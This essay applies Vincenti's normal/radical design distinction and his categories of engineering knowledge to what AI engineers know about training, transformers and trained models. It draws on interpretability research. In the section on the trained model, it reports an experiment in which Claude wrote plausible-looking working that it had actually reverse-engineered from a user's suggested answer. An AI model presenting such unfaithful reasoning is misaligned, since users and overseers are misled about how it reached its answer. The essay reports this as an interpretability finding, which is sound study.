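# Normal and radical design: what engineers' knowledge can say about future AI systems

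## What normal design and radical design mean

Normal design and radical design are terms from the history of technology. Engineers do normal design when they improve a kind of device and already know how it works and how it is usually laid out. They do radical design when they lack one or both of these pieces of knowledge. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, set out the distinction in a 1990 book, and software engineers and philosophers of engineering have used it since.

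The distinction matters when people ask those who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems what such systems will do ten or twenty years from now. Someone who has spent years designing and repairing today's systems knows a great deal, but it is less clear how much of that knowledge helps answer the question. An engineer who has built forty bridges of one type can say useful things about the forty-first. The same experience may be of little help in predicting a way of crossing rivers that nobody has invented yet, though it would be rash to assume that it is of no help. Future AI systems could resemble either case.

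### From normal science to normal design

The word "normal" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "normal science" to mean research that builds on past achievements which a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its work. He called these achievements paradigms. A paradigm is novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and it leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Before Newton, according to Kuhn, all writers on optics had to rebuild the field from its foundations because they shared no body of belief that they could take for granted.

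Researchers who share a paradigm can concentrate. Once most researchers studying electricity had accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory, they stopped revisiting fundamentals, designed special equipment and studied selected effects in far more detail. But that concentration narrows what they look for. In a later chapter, *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn described normal science as highly cumulative and added that it "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory".

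His story about the discovery of oxygen shows what can go wrong. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both used a standard test for the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and chemists were confident from past experience that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men took it for a form of ordinary air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and with four times as much nitric oxide almost nothing remained. The test had worked for the gases that chemists already knew, but they could not tell from those results that it would mislead them about a new one.

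Edward Constant, a historian of technology, applied the idea to engineering in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He used "normal technology" for what technological communities usually do, which is to improve an accepted tradition or apply it under "new or more stringent conditions". Vincenti quoted this definition in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) and used "normal design" for the design work done within normal technology. In *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy* (1992), he noted that Constant had derived the concept of normal technology from Kuhn's.

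Normal design resembles Kuhn's normal science in that the members of a community accept a shared starting point and do not reconsider it each time. They differ in that Kuhn's normal scientists do not set out to find anything fundamentally new, while normal designers try to make a better device than the last one. Vincenti allowed that this may take a good deal of invention.

### The two things a designer may or may not know

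An engineer doing normal design "knows at the outset how the device in question works", in Vincenti's words, and also knows its customary features. The engineer has good reason to expect that a proper design along customary lines will do its job, since earlier devices of the same kind did. In radical design, the engineer largely does not know how to arrange the device, or even how it works. Nobody on the team has seen such a device before, and they have no presumption of success. They aim only for something that functions well enough to justify further development.

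Vincenti's example is the aircraft engine. Before the turbojet, designers took for granted that an engine would have pistons, run on petrol and follow the four-stroke cycle. For high-powered engines, they also followed custom in choosing the type of valve and the arrangement of the cylinders. Air-cooled cylinders went in a circle around the shaft, and liquid-cooled ones in straight banks. The remaining work was often very demanding, since the engine had to become lighter, more economical or more powerful. The people who started work on the turbojet, in which a turbine drives a compressor and a jet of hot gas pushes the aircraft forward, had few such conventions to rely on.

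These two pieces of knowledge are called the operational principle and the normal configuration. The operational principle, a term Vincenti took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is the account of how a device's parts together achieve its purpose. The normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that a community of engineers agrees best embodies that principle. Van Gorp and Van de Poel, in *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, illustrate the operational principle with two lamps. In an incandescent bulb, a current heats a tungsten wire until it gives off light. In a fluorescent tube, a voltage across a gas excites mercury atoms, the atoms emit ultraviolet light, and a powder on the glass turns this into visible light. Both lamps light a room, but an expert on tungsten wire would have to learn most of the physics of the tube from scratch.

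Van Gorp and Van de Poel also extend the definitions in two ways. They count materials as part of the configuration, because a switch from steel to plastic often requires new knowledge and new testing methods. They also call a design radical when the designers know the conventional principle and layout but have decided not to use them. This second extension covers a situation rather different from Vincenti's. Designers who abandon a working design can still measure their new one against it and return to it if necessary, which the makers of the first device of its kind cannot do.

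### How firm the distinction is

Vincenti acknowledged "middle levels of novelty" where the line between normal and radical design is hard to draw, but he thought the difference real enough to serve as a basis for analysis. He saw normal design as creative rather than routine. It changes incrementally over time as designers pursue more ambitious goals. It also accounts for by far the most engineering, and he named Boeing, General Motors and Bechtel as firms whose vast design offices do mainly normal design.

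Devices also move from radical to normal design. Jackson (2008), in *Problems, Solutions and Requirements*, a conference talk for software engineers, traced the motor car from Karl Benz's vehicle of 1886 to a Toyota Camry of 1992. Benz's car had three wheels, a belt drive, no gearbox and a tiller for steering, and the driver sat in the middle. Designers gradually settled on features such as four wheels, a closed cab and brakes on every wheel, until the car had a standard set of named components. Jackson argued that such a structure gives engineers a place to store what they learn from failures. Metal fatigue cracked the fuselages of the Comet, an early jet airliner, starting at the corners of the windows. Engineers could then attach the lesson to a particular component of a particular kind of aircraft. A general principle about fatigue would have been harder to recall at the right moment.

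Age alone does not bring a field to this stage. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson complained that too many areas of software development had not specialised enough to build up the repertoires of normal designs that reliable engineering depends on. He saw specialisation in some software, such as compilers and file systems, and wanted more of it in software for particular applications. AI systems are partly software, so this is some reason not to assume that AI development is normal design just because the field is busy and well funded.

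Even in a mature field, engineers' knowledge may not hold beyond the kind of design it was developed for. Jackson took the example of aircraft that are "satisfactory to fly" from Vincenti's book. In 1918 nobody could say what pilots meant by this, or which properties of an aeroplane would produce it. By 1943 engineers had part of the answer in measurable quantities, such as how hard the pilot must pull on the stick for a given acceleration. These answers applied to the normal configuration of the time, a symmetrical aircraft with a straight wing and its tail at the rear. Twenty-five years of work had not settled how much of this would hold for an aeroplane of a different shape.

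Vincenti was similarly careful about the reach of his own account. He restricted his book to normal design because the knowledge involved is more circumscribed and easier to handle, and because there was enough to deal with "without opening the Pandora's box of technical invention". He also left out production and operation almost entirely, though he said that a complete theory of engineering knowledge would have to give them equal attention. So anyone who uses his analysis to judge what engineers can know about a radically new device is extending it to a case he chose to leave out. The extension may be sound, but it needs its own argument beyond an appeal to Vincenti's authority.

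### One product, several levels

Engineers design a device at many levels, which together form the design hierarchy. An aircraft project starts by defining what the aircraft is for. Below that come the overall layout, major components such as the wing, the subdivisions of those components, and finally specific problems such as the profile of the wing or the rivets in its skin. According to Van Gorp and Van de Poel, Vincenti used this hierarchy as a second dimension alongside the type of design, so that one can ask at each level whether the work is normal or radical. The answer can differ within one product. A piston engine with an unusual kind of valve, for example, would be new in one component and conventional everywhere else.

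Van Gorp and Van de Poel describe a fuller example, the DutchEVO, a sustainable family city car that a team at Delft University of Technology designed to weigh no more than 400 kilograms empty. European family cars usually weighed about 1,200 kilograms, and even the two-seater Smart weighed 720. At first the team did not know whether a car with the usual layout could meet the target. They eventually chose a standard engine, which was a normal component, but the car as a whole was radical, with a floor structure, side panels and doors very different from those of other cars.

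By changing the layout, the team also lost the usual standards for judging a car. Designers of conventional cars in Europe could aim at good results in the EuroNCAP crash tests. The Delft team rejected this target because it concluded that the tests push designers towards heavy cars and that a good score does not guarantee protection in, say, a crash into a tree. It adopted its own norms instead. One was to choose the lighter option wherever there was a choice. Another was that the driver should feel a little vulnerable, because team members had noticed that they took more risks in modern cars than in an old Citroën 2CV. By contrast, the engineers whom Van Gorp watched designing pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants could consult directives, technical standards and certifying bodies, although the standards did not define which accidents to plan for. Four case studies, two of each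 type, cannot establish a general law, but they suggest that designers who leave the customary layout lose some of the means of telling whether a design is good, as well as some of their confidence that it will work.

### The terms of machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each unit responds to each input, and a large network has billions of them or more. Training is the automatic procedure that sets the parameters. A computer runs the network on examples, measures the error and changes every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but not the individual parameters.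 A trained network therefore differs from an aircraft engine, whose designers decide the dimensions of each part.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, which also enables it to produce text. Nearly all of today's large language models use the transformer, a layout that Google researchers published in 2017. Its characteristic component, attention, lets the network use information from other parts of the text when it processes each word. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent, in current usage, is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Software around the model carries out the actions that the model's output specifies, feeds the results back as new input and repeats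 the cycle until the task ends.

An agent thus has a design hierarchy, with the agent and its tools at the top, then the language model, the transformer's layers, and the arithmetic inside a layer. A team could use conventional designs at the lower levels and an untried one at the top.

### Three departures from a proven design

Engineers can move away from a proven design in three main ways, and they give up a different piece of knowledge in each.

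- A larger scale. The engineers keep the operational principle and the arrangement, and build the device bigger, or run it under harder conditions, than anyone has before. Training a transformer with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text is a step of this kind. They leave the tested range, which is the span of sizes, conditions and uses in which people have observed how the design behaves.
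- A new arrangement of known parts. The engineers understand each component but connect the components in a way for which they have no customary pattern. Someone who takes a familiar language model and sets a hundred copies of it to work together on one task, each with its own tools, has made this sort of change.
- A new operational principle. The device achieves its purpose in a different way, as the turbojet did by comparison with the piston engine. In AI, one example would be a system that did its work by some means other than a trained neural network.

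The last of these is radical design by anyone's definition, and a new arrangement is radical at the level where the arrangement changes. Changes of scale are harder to classify. Constant's "more stringent conditions" belong to normal technology, and a bigger version of a familiar device passes both of Vincenti's tests for normal design, since its designers know how it works and how its parts go together. Yet Jackson labelled the Tacoma Narrows Bridge radical. It was a suspension bridge, a type engineers knew well, but its span was 72 times its width, and the wind set its roadway oscillating. Jackson's label looks like a mistake on Vincenti's wording, but it shows a gap in the definitions. They concern what designers know when they begin, and designers can know both things about a device and still be wrong about how it will behave at a size nobody has built.

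Real projects mix these departures. A company may enlarge a model and connect it to new tools in the same year, and engineers may then struggle to tell which change produced a surprising result. People who ask what AI will do in twenty years usually don't specify which of these departures will separate those systems from the ones engineers know now.

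## Six kinds of engineering knowledge

Vincenti sorted the knowledge engineers need to build a device into six categories: fundamental design concepts, which include how that kind of device works and its usual layout; criteria and specifications, which set targets; theoretical tools, such as formulas; quantitative data, such as measurements; practical considerations, such as what the workshop can make; and design instrumentalities, or knowledge of how to go about the job. He drew them from his own career in aeronautics and from five case studies of American aircraft development between 1908 and 1953. Guy Tremblay notes in *Software design knowledge and Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge* (2001) that Vincenti thought it risky to generalise from one field, although he believed the scheme might apply to all engineering.

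### The operational principle

Fundamental design concepts are the operational principle and the normal configuration. An aeroplane's operational principle is that air moving past a fixed wing pushes it up, while a separate engine keeps the machine moving forward. People who tried to fly by flapping wings were using another principle, in which one mechanism had to do both jobs. The normal configuration around 1940 had a single straight wing and a tail at the rear. Engineers rarely state these concepts, since even trainees already know basics such as that an aeroplane has wings. Vincenti remarked that the concepts may exist only in the back of a designer's mind.

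Vincenti took the term "operational principle" from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi described natural science as an expansion of observing and technology as an expansion of contriving (quoted in Beira 2026, *Michael Polanyi and Technology*). In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson explains such a principle with a pendulum clock. A falling weight turns a barrel, and gears pass the turning force to the hands and to a toothed escapement wheel. The pendulum lets this wheel move forward one tooth at each swing. Since the pendulum swings at a nearly constant rate, the position of the hands shows how much time has passed since someone set them.

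Polanyi held that nobody could get this account from physics and chemistry alone. In a passage that Jackson quotes, he argued that someone who recorded the position and composition of every piece of brass and steel in the clock would still not know whether it was a machine, how it worked or what people used it for. A broken clock obeys the laws of physics as well as a good one does, and only someone who knows that it is meant to tell the time can call it broken. The logical reason, which Kroes (2001) gives in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, is that different structures can serve the same function and one object can serve several, so nobody can deduce function from structure or structure from function.

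Someone could still take a strange clock apart and work out its purpose. People do this with old machines, but they rely on ideas about what people want machines for. Polanyi went further and called physical investigation of a machine "meaningless" unless the investigator already has its operational principle in view. This seems too strong, because taking a thing apart is one way of finding the principle. But the weaker claim, that a full list of a device's parts is not yet an understanding of the device, is still a problem for the builders of a neural network. They have such a list, since they can print out every parameter.

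Jackson also uses the clock to show that a device works only in a certain setting. A pendulum clock fails on a ship at sea, and it fails under oil. He adds that the laws of nature would perhaps let an engineer calculate how the clock would behave on the moon, but that this would be pointless because nobody means to use it there. The calculation is easy enough. For small swings, a pendulum of length *L* takes a time

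T = 2π√(L/g)

to swing there and back, where *g* is the strength of gravity. Gravity on the moon is about a sixth of the Earth's, so each swing takes about two and a half times as long, and in one hour the hands would advance by only 24 minutes or so. A clockmaker has no use for this figure. Somebody who wants to know what a familiar device will do in unfamiliar conditions would be very glad of it, and can have it only because the theory of the pendulum covers both places.

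### What pilots wanted

Criteria and specifications turn a general goal into numerical targets. According to Tremblay, Vincenti thought the important knowledge was which criteria to choose. Once engineers know which quantity matters, they can argue about what its value should be. Meridji, whose thesis applies Vincenti's scheme to software engineering, adds that this category exists only in engineering, because scientists want to understand things and do not need concrete targets.

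Vincenti's example is the 25-year search for what pilots meant by "satisfactory to fly". Pilots also asked for aircraft that were stable, responsive and unsurprising, but designers could do little with these words until they had replaced them with measurable limits.

Vincenti divided the work into seven steps, some of which overlapped in time:

1. Engineers and pilots got to know the aircraft and recognised that there was a problem.
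2. Engineers picked out the basic variables and worked out concepts for analysing them.
3. They developed instruments for recording these variables in flight, and pilots developed flying techniques that made the measurements possible.
4. Pilots flew more, and their opinions about what they liked became more precise.
5. Researchers combined the concepts, the instruments and the pilots' opinions in a deliberate research programme.
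6. They measured the relevant characteristics of a wide range of aircraft.
7. They compared the measurements with what pilots thought of the same aircraft, and wrote general specifications from the comparison.

Engineers could not have derived the limits on how hard a pilot must pull from the physics of the aircraft alone, because those limits also depend on human arms and nerves. Passages from Vincenti's book in the online collection *eng qua eng* describe pilot and aircraft as one system, in which the pilot feels the controls, watches the horizon and reacts.

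Mathematics did not always help. For about twenty-five years, aeronautical researchers worried mainly about a slow oscillation in which an aircraft gently climbs and dives. Vincenti called them "blinded" by it, and took the episode as a warning that uncritical use of mathematical theory can mislead engineers. One of the most durable conclusions came without calculation. A very stable aeroplane returns to steady flight by itself but also resists the pilot, so designers have to balance stability against control. During the 1920s the community settled on aircraft that were stable but not too stable. This judgement required aircraft to fly, and Vincenti described people reaching it "more or less instinctively" over three decades, as flying experience accumulated.

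### Theory, and measurement where theory fell short

Theoretical tools range from pure mathematics to rough formulas that engineers know to be false but find useful. They also include concepts for thinking about a design before anyone calculates. One of Vincenti's cases is control-volume analysis. An engineer draws an imaginary boundary around, say, an engine and accounts for everything that flows in and out across it. If air enters at speed *v*₁ and leaves at speed *v*₂, and a mass *m* of it passes through every second, the thrust is roughly

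F = m(v₂ − v₁)

and the engineer need not know what the air does in between. This holds for a jet as well as for a propeller. Physics textbooks of the period left the method out, because physicists had little need for it, and Vincenti used this as evidence that engineers produce theory of their own.

Engineers also have to find out how far they can rely on a theory. In January 1946, Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology published calculations of the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speed, using a simplified linear theory. Half a century later, Vincenti returned to this theory in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, which examines how engineers tested it to see whether they could design with it. Sometimes there was no theory to test, as when David Davis devised a successful wing without a theoretical basis for knowing why it worked.

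Quantitative data are the numbers that go into the formulas. Some describe how things are, such as the strength of an aluminium alloy, and others prescribe how things should be, such as a factor of safety. Engineers often use such numbers in place of a theory. In the 1930s nobody could calculate the drag from air friction on a wing section, so engineers tested wings in a wind tunnel, subtracted the effects they could calculate, and kept the remainder as data.

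The propeller tests of William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford University are Vincenti's main case of this kind. A propeller blade is harder to analyse than a wing because it turns while it moves forward, so each part meets the air at a different speed and angle. Engineers could treat the blade as a row of small wings and add up the forces, but they then had to correct for the influence of the parts on one another and for several other effects. In *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, Durand and Lesley checked this procedure against their measurements. They found that the corrections rested either on experimental data or on uncertain assumptions, and called the situation "far from satisfactory". Watts (1920), in a textbook on aircraft propellers, warned that readers who hoped for a strictly logical and mathematical theory would be disappointed, but hoped that those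 who wanted to design a propeller for actual use would be more satisfied.

So Durand and Lesley used parameter variation. They made model propellers that differed systematically in shape, such as in blade width and pitch. Pitch is the distance a propeller would travel in one turn if it were screwing itself through something solid. They ran each model in a wind tunnel and measured how hard it pulled and how much power it took to turn. The first series had 48 models. By Jackson's account, they tested 150 designs in all between 1915 and 1926.

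Designers got charts. The quantity they cared about most was efficiency, the share of the engine's power that ends up moving the aircraft:

η = TV / P

Here *T* is the thrust, *V* the speed of flight and *P* the power the engine supplies. A propeller that pulls with 2,000 newtons at 50 metres per second delivers 100 kilowatts, so if the engine supplies 125 kilowatts the efficiency is 80 per cent. A designer who knew the engine and the intended speed could look up which shape wasted the least power, using similarity formulas to scale from a model to a full-size propeller. Durand and Lesley checked this scaling by measuring five full-size propellers on a flying aeroplane and comparing them with models of the same form. They reported the results near the end of the programme in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926).

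Some understanding came from analyzing the data afterwards. The *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* critically examines the measurements to find the mechanism behind them. Plotting the speed of the air stream behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips gave a straight line, but only within the range of conditions that occur in flight. The slope of the line depended chiefly on the width of the blades.

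Joseph Pitt (2001), in *What Engineers Know*, argues from knowledge of this sort that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. People sneer at "cookbook engineering", he says, but a good table of stresses keeps its value when scientists replace their theories, and an engineer can use it anywhere "as long as you factor in the appropriate contingencies". The propeller charts support his claim in part, since designers could use them whatever anyone thought about the theory of blades. But an engineer can factor in only the contingencies that somebody has noticed, and a propeller chart covers only the shapes and speeds that somebody has tested. Knowledge of this kind can be independent of theory and still depend heavily on the device and the conditions.

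### What engineers learn on the job

Schmidt (2008), a structural engineer, describes practical considerations as information that engineers learn mostly on the job. Flush riveting is an example. When manufacturers began to cover aircraft with metal, they fixed the skin with dome-headed rivets, and the domes caused drag. The obvious remedy was to sink the heads level with the surface. But the skin was usually no more than a millimetre thick, and a mechanic had to make room for the rivet head without weakening the metal or letting it work loose in flight. Several companies took from 1930 to 1950 to solve this properly. Mechanics developed a feel for how much pressure to apply, and designers had to learn what the shop floor could do. Vincenti thought that such knowledge often moves into another category when somebody codifies it.

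Design instrumentalities are engineers' knowledge of how to design. They include procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgement. Aircraft designers, for example, divide wing design into the outline, the cross-section and the devices that increase lift for landing. They work on each partly separately, then go back and forth until the pieces fit. Many also think by analogy or in pictures. The judgement about how stable an aeroplane should be belongs in this category as much as under criteria.

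Judgement is hard to check. A study of structural engineers, also excerpted in *eng qua eng*, describes how they sometimes rejected a mathematically sound result because it did not seem reasonable, and admired colleagues more for judgement than for mathematics. But nobody could verify such a judgement without waiting years to see whether the building stood. Bridge designers can at least draw on their profession's record of many bridges that stood and a few that fell. Engineers working on a new kind of device have only their own judgement, with no such record to correct it.

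### Where the knowledge comes from

Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge: transfer from science, invention, theoretical engineering research, experimental engineering research, design practice, production, and direct trial, by which he meant putting the actual device to work. He matched them to the six categories in a table, which he offered as a basis for discussion rather than as firm divisions. The propeller charts came mostly from experimental research. The flying-qualities limits needed experiment and years of direct trial, and knowledge of riveting came from production.

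Some of these activities can begin before a device exists. Scientists may already have a relevant theory, and an engineer can test a model. Production and direct trial have to wait until there is something to make and use. Vincenti's comparison of the Wright brothers with the early French aviators shows what engineers can do in the meantime. Both began experimenting at about the same time. The French did little theoretical analysis, so they had to fly their ideas to find out which were good. The Wrights used analysis and experiment to discard bad ideas on the ground, and they had a working flying machine first. They still had to test their ideas in flight, but by then they had far better designs to try.

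Engineering knowledge can also be divided into descriptive, prescriptive and tacit knowledge, a division that cuts across the categories. Descriptive knowledge concerns how things are, such as the measured efficiency of a propeller. Prescriptive knowledge concerns how things should be to reach a desired end, such as the instruction to use a certain factor of safety. Tacit knowledge is what people have but cannot put into words, such as the rivet mechanic's feel. Vincenti connected these kinds of knowledge with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. On Vincenti's account, knowing-that consists of descriptive and prescriptive knowledge, and knowing-how consists of prescriptive and tacit knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge belongs to both because a recipe can be a sentence in a book or a thing that a cook does.

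In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. He pointed out that cyclists may have an entirely wrong idea of how they balance and still ride well. The same must be true of some engineers. Being good at building a device is therefore strong evidence that an engineer can build another, but weak evidence that the engineer's explanation of it is right.

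### Gaps and blurred borders

Vincenti admitted that the six categories overlap, and Tremblay found them hard to apply when he sorted topics in software design for a guide to what software engineers should know. He revised his classification several times and wrote that he came to slightly different interpretations almost every time he reread the book. Standard software patterns seemed to him to be practical considerations, until he remembered that Vincenti thought of these as mostly unwritten, whereas pattern catalogues exist to write them down. He also found few topics that counted as criteria or quantitative data, and took this as a sign that software design was not yet a mature field in 2001.

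Another critic, Kroes, objects that Vincenti has no category for knowledge of functions, such as knowing that a certain round object is for steering a car. Kroes grants that operational principles come closest, because they explain how the parts achieve a purpose. But Vincenti did not analyse what kind of knowledge this is or how it relates to knowledge of physical properties.

Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that methods fit nowhere in Vincenti's list. By a method they mean an explicit series of steps that people can teach and follow, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers estimate how likely and how severe each possible failure would be. Methods are not theoretical tools, because a method is guidance on using such tools. Practical considerations, as Vincenti discussed them, are about what the design should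 be like, not how the work should proceed. Under design instrumentalities, he wrote mostly about thought processes and very general strategies. They suggest some reasons for the gap: his examples date from before computer tools were common, he made no reference to the German tradition of research on design methods, and regulators of safety-critical systems have since made particular methods compulsory.

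They may not be right about the last category. Vincenti did include structured procedures among the design instrumentalities, and Tremblay put all software design methods there, calling this probably the easiest part of his task. A better criticism may be that the category is too wide, because it includes both written procedures, which an outsider can check and a rival firm can copy, and the judgement of a senior designer, which leaves when the designer does. Estimating how much of a company's knowledge would survive the loss of its best people requires separating the two.

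Stacey and colleagues also endorse Günter Ropohl's 1997 proposal for a category of sociotechnical knowledge, which concerns how devices and the people and institutions around them affect one another. The flying-qualities work contains some of this, but only for one pilot in one cockpit. Vincenti's scheme has no obvious place for knowledge of how many thousands of aircraft affect airports, cities or wars.

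None of these critics wants to remove a category, and Stacey and colleagues still consider the list the most useful one for explaining to outsiders what engineers know. It works well enough as a set of questions for any group of engineers. Do they know how the device works? Do they know which qualities to aim for, and can they measure them? Do they have a theory as well as numbers? For this purpose, it hardly matters which heading a method belongs under. A group that could answer yes to every question might still not know what its devices will do to the world around them.

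## Whether machine learning engineers know how their systems work

Engineers who make AI systems work with a training procedure, a network architecture and the trained model that results. They can explain the training procedure nearly as well as a clockmaker can explain a clock, and they can say what each kind of layer in the architecture does. But they can explain only some of the behaviour of the trained model, which is what customers use. So how much engineers have of the knowledge in Vincenti's first category, which covers how a device works and how it is usually laid out, differs for each of the three.

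### The training procedure

The rule by which training changes a network's parameters is short. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write its simplest form, gradient descent, as

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the error on the examples, called the loss, and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

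By Polanyi's standard this is an operational principle, and it also helps engineers find faults. Suppose the loss near its lowest point has the shape of a bowl, λx²/2, where x is the distance from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the bowl curves. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is below 2/η, x shrinks towards zero, but if λ is any higher, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. An engineer who sees the loss shoot upwards will therefore try a smaller learning rate.

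Real networks can train at this limit. In experiments that Simon and colleagues review, the sharpness of the curve rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then hovered there. Theorists have since explained much of the hovering. Because the loss surface is not a perfect bowl, the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

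A larger gap in engineers' knowledge is why networks trained to reduce error on the training examples also work on new cases, which is what people want from them. Large networks handle new cases better than classical learning theory can explain. It is also unclear why Adam and Muon, two refinements of gradient descent, beat the plain version when engineers train large language models. So engineers know how gradient descent reduces error, but they know mostly from experience that reducing error produces useful systems.

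### The transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which sit between the attention layers, process the information at each token separately. At the end, a fixed calculation turns the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to choose the next token.

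Engineers therefore know what each kind of layer can do, but they don't know from this what a particular layer does in a particular trained network. They are like someone who understands a computer's processor and memory but has never seen the program it is running.

Comparisons between architectures support the same conclusion. Engineers argued for years about whether transformers recognise images better than convolutional networks, an older architecture that scans a picture in small patches. According to Simon and colleagues, the two perform similarly when they get the same computing power, data and training recipe. Two image generators with different architectures even produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. If different architectures give such similar results, the data and training must account for much of what a network does. Simon and colleagues find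 this encouraging for theory, because shared behaviour suggests a simple common cause. It also means that an engineer can know an architecture thoroughly and still have little idea what the trained network will do.

### The trained model

Polanyi thought a full list of parts insufficient for understanding a clock, and engineers have such a list for a trained model. They can also record every number the network computes while it answers a question. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, since nothing about the process is hidden. But a list of billions of numbers doesn't explain how the model finds the capital of Texas. Engineers are better placed than somebody who has dug up a strange clock, because they know what the model is for, but they don't know how its parts serve that purpose.

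Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply this link. Individual units of the network are a poor place to start, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, and so smears each concept across many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, got around this by building a stand-in for the model:

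1. They trained a second set of units to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, with a penalty that kept most units inactive at any moment. These new units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. For one chosen prompt, they added corrections for the stand-in's remaining errors and copied the original model's attention patterns, so that the output matched exactly.
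3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and kept the strongest links.
4. They changed features inside the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the links.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The links ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, with a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

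They also studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". They had expected the need for a rhyme to affect the model's output only at the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing those features changed the ending only when it was done at the line break. The researchers had started with the wrong operational principle and the investigation corrected it, although Polanyi had called it meaningless to investigate a machine physically without its operational principle in view.

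Engineers also can't find out how a model works just by asking it. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a hard calculation together with a suggested answer. Its written working looked like a calculation, but the researchers found from the links that it had produced an intermediate number by working backwards from the suggestion. When they varied the suggested answer, the written working changed to arrive at it.

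These are real explanations of how a model did something, but each covers one prompt and often one word. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even the successes captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published cases are the ones that worked. The method also doesn't explain why the attention layers move the information they do. For a small 18-layer model, the best uncorrected stand-in picked the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy ones. Corrections make the outputs match by construction, so that match doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same.

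Changing the original model is therefore the most important step. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels for groups of features before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit a story to the results afterwards. They also admit that the way they intervene guarantees the result of some checks on internal features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They call interpretability a "pre-paradigmatic field" still looking for the right abstractions. This puts it roughly where Kuhn placed optics before Newton.

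Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came closer to an account of the whole model. They asked which of its internal states it could put into words. For each layer ℓ they measured how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one, and averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's state by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual last step, which gives a ranked list of words that this state tends to make the model produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the part of the internal state that the lens picks out was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This finding concerns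 how the model is organised, whatever the prompt.

This work is still far from a clockmaker's explanation. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens reads. The work has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory inspired it, discussed it with Anthropic over several rounds, and the report changed partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). The article *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model. However, Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments on Claude.

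### The alchemy dispute

Engineers have argued in public about how much this ignorance matters. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar comparison in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020, *Enchanted Determinism*), but he was an outsider, whereas Rahimi was accepting a prize from the field he criticised. Rahimi wanted society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

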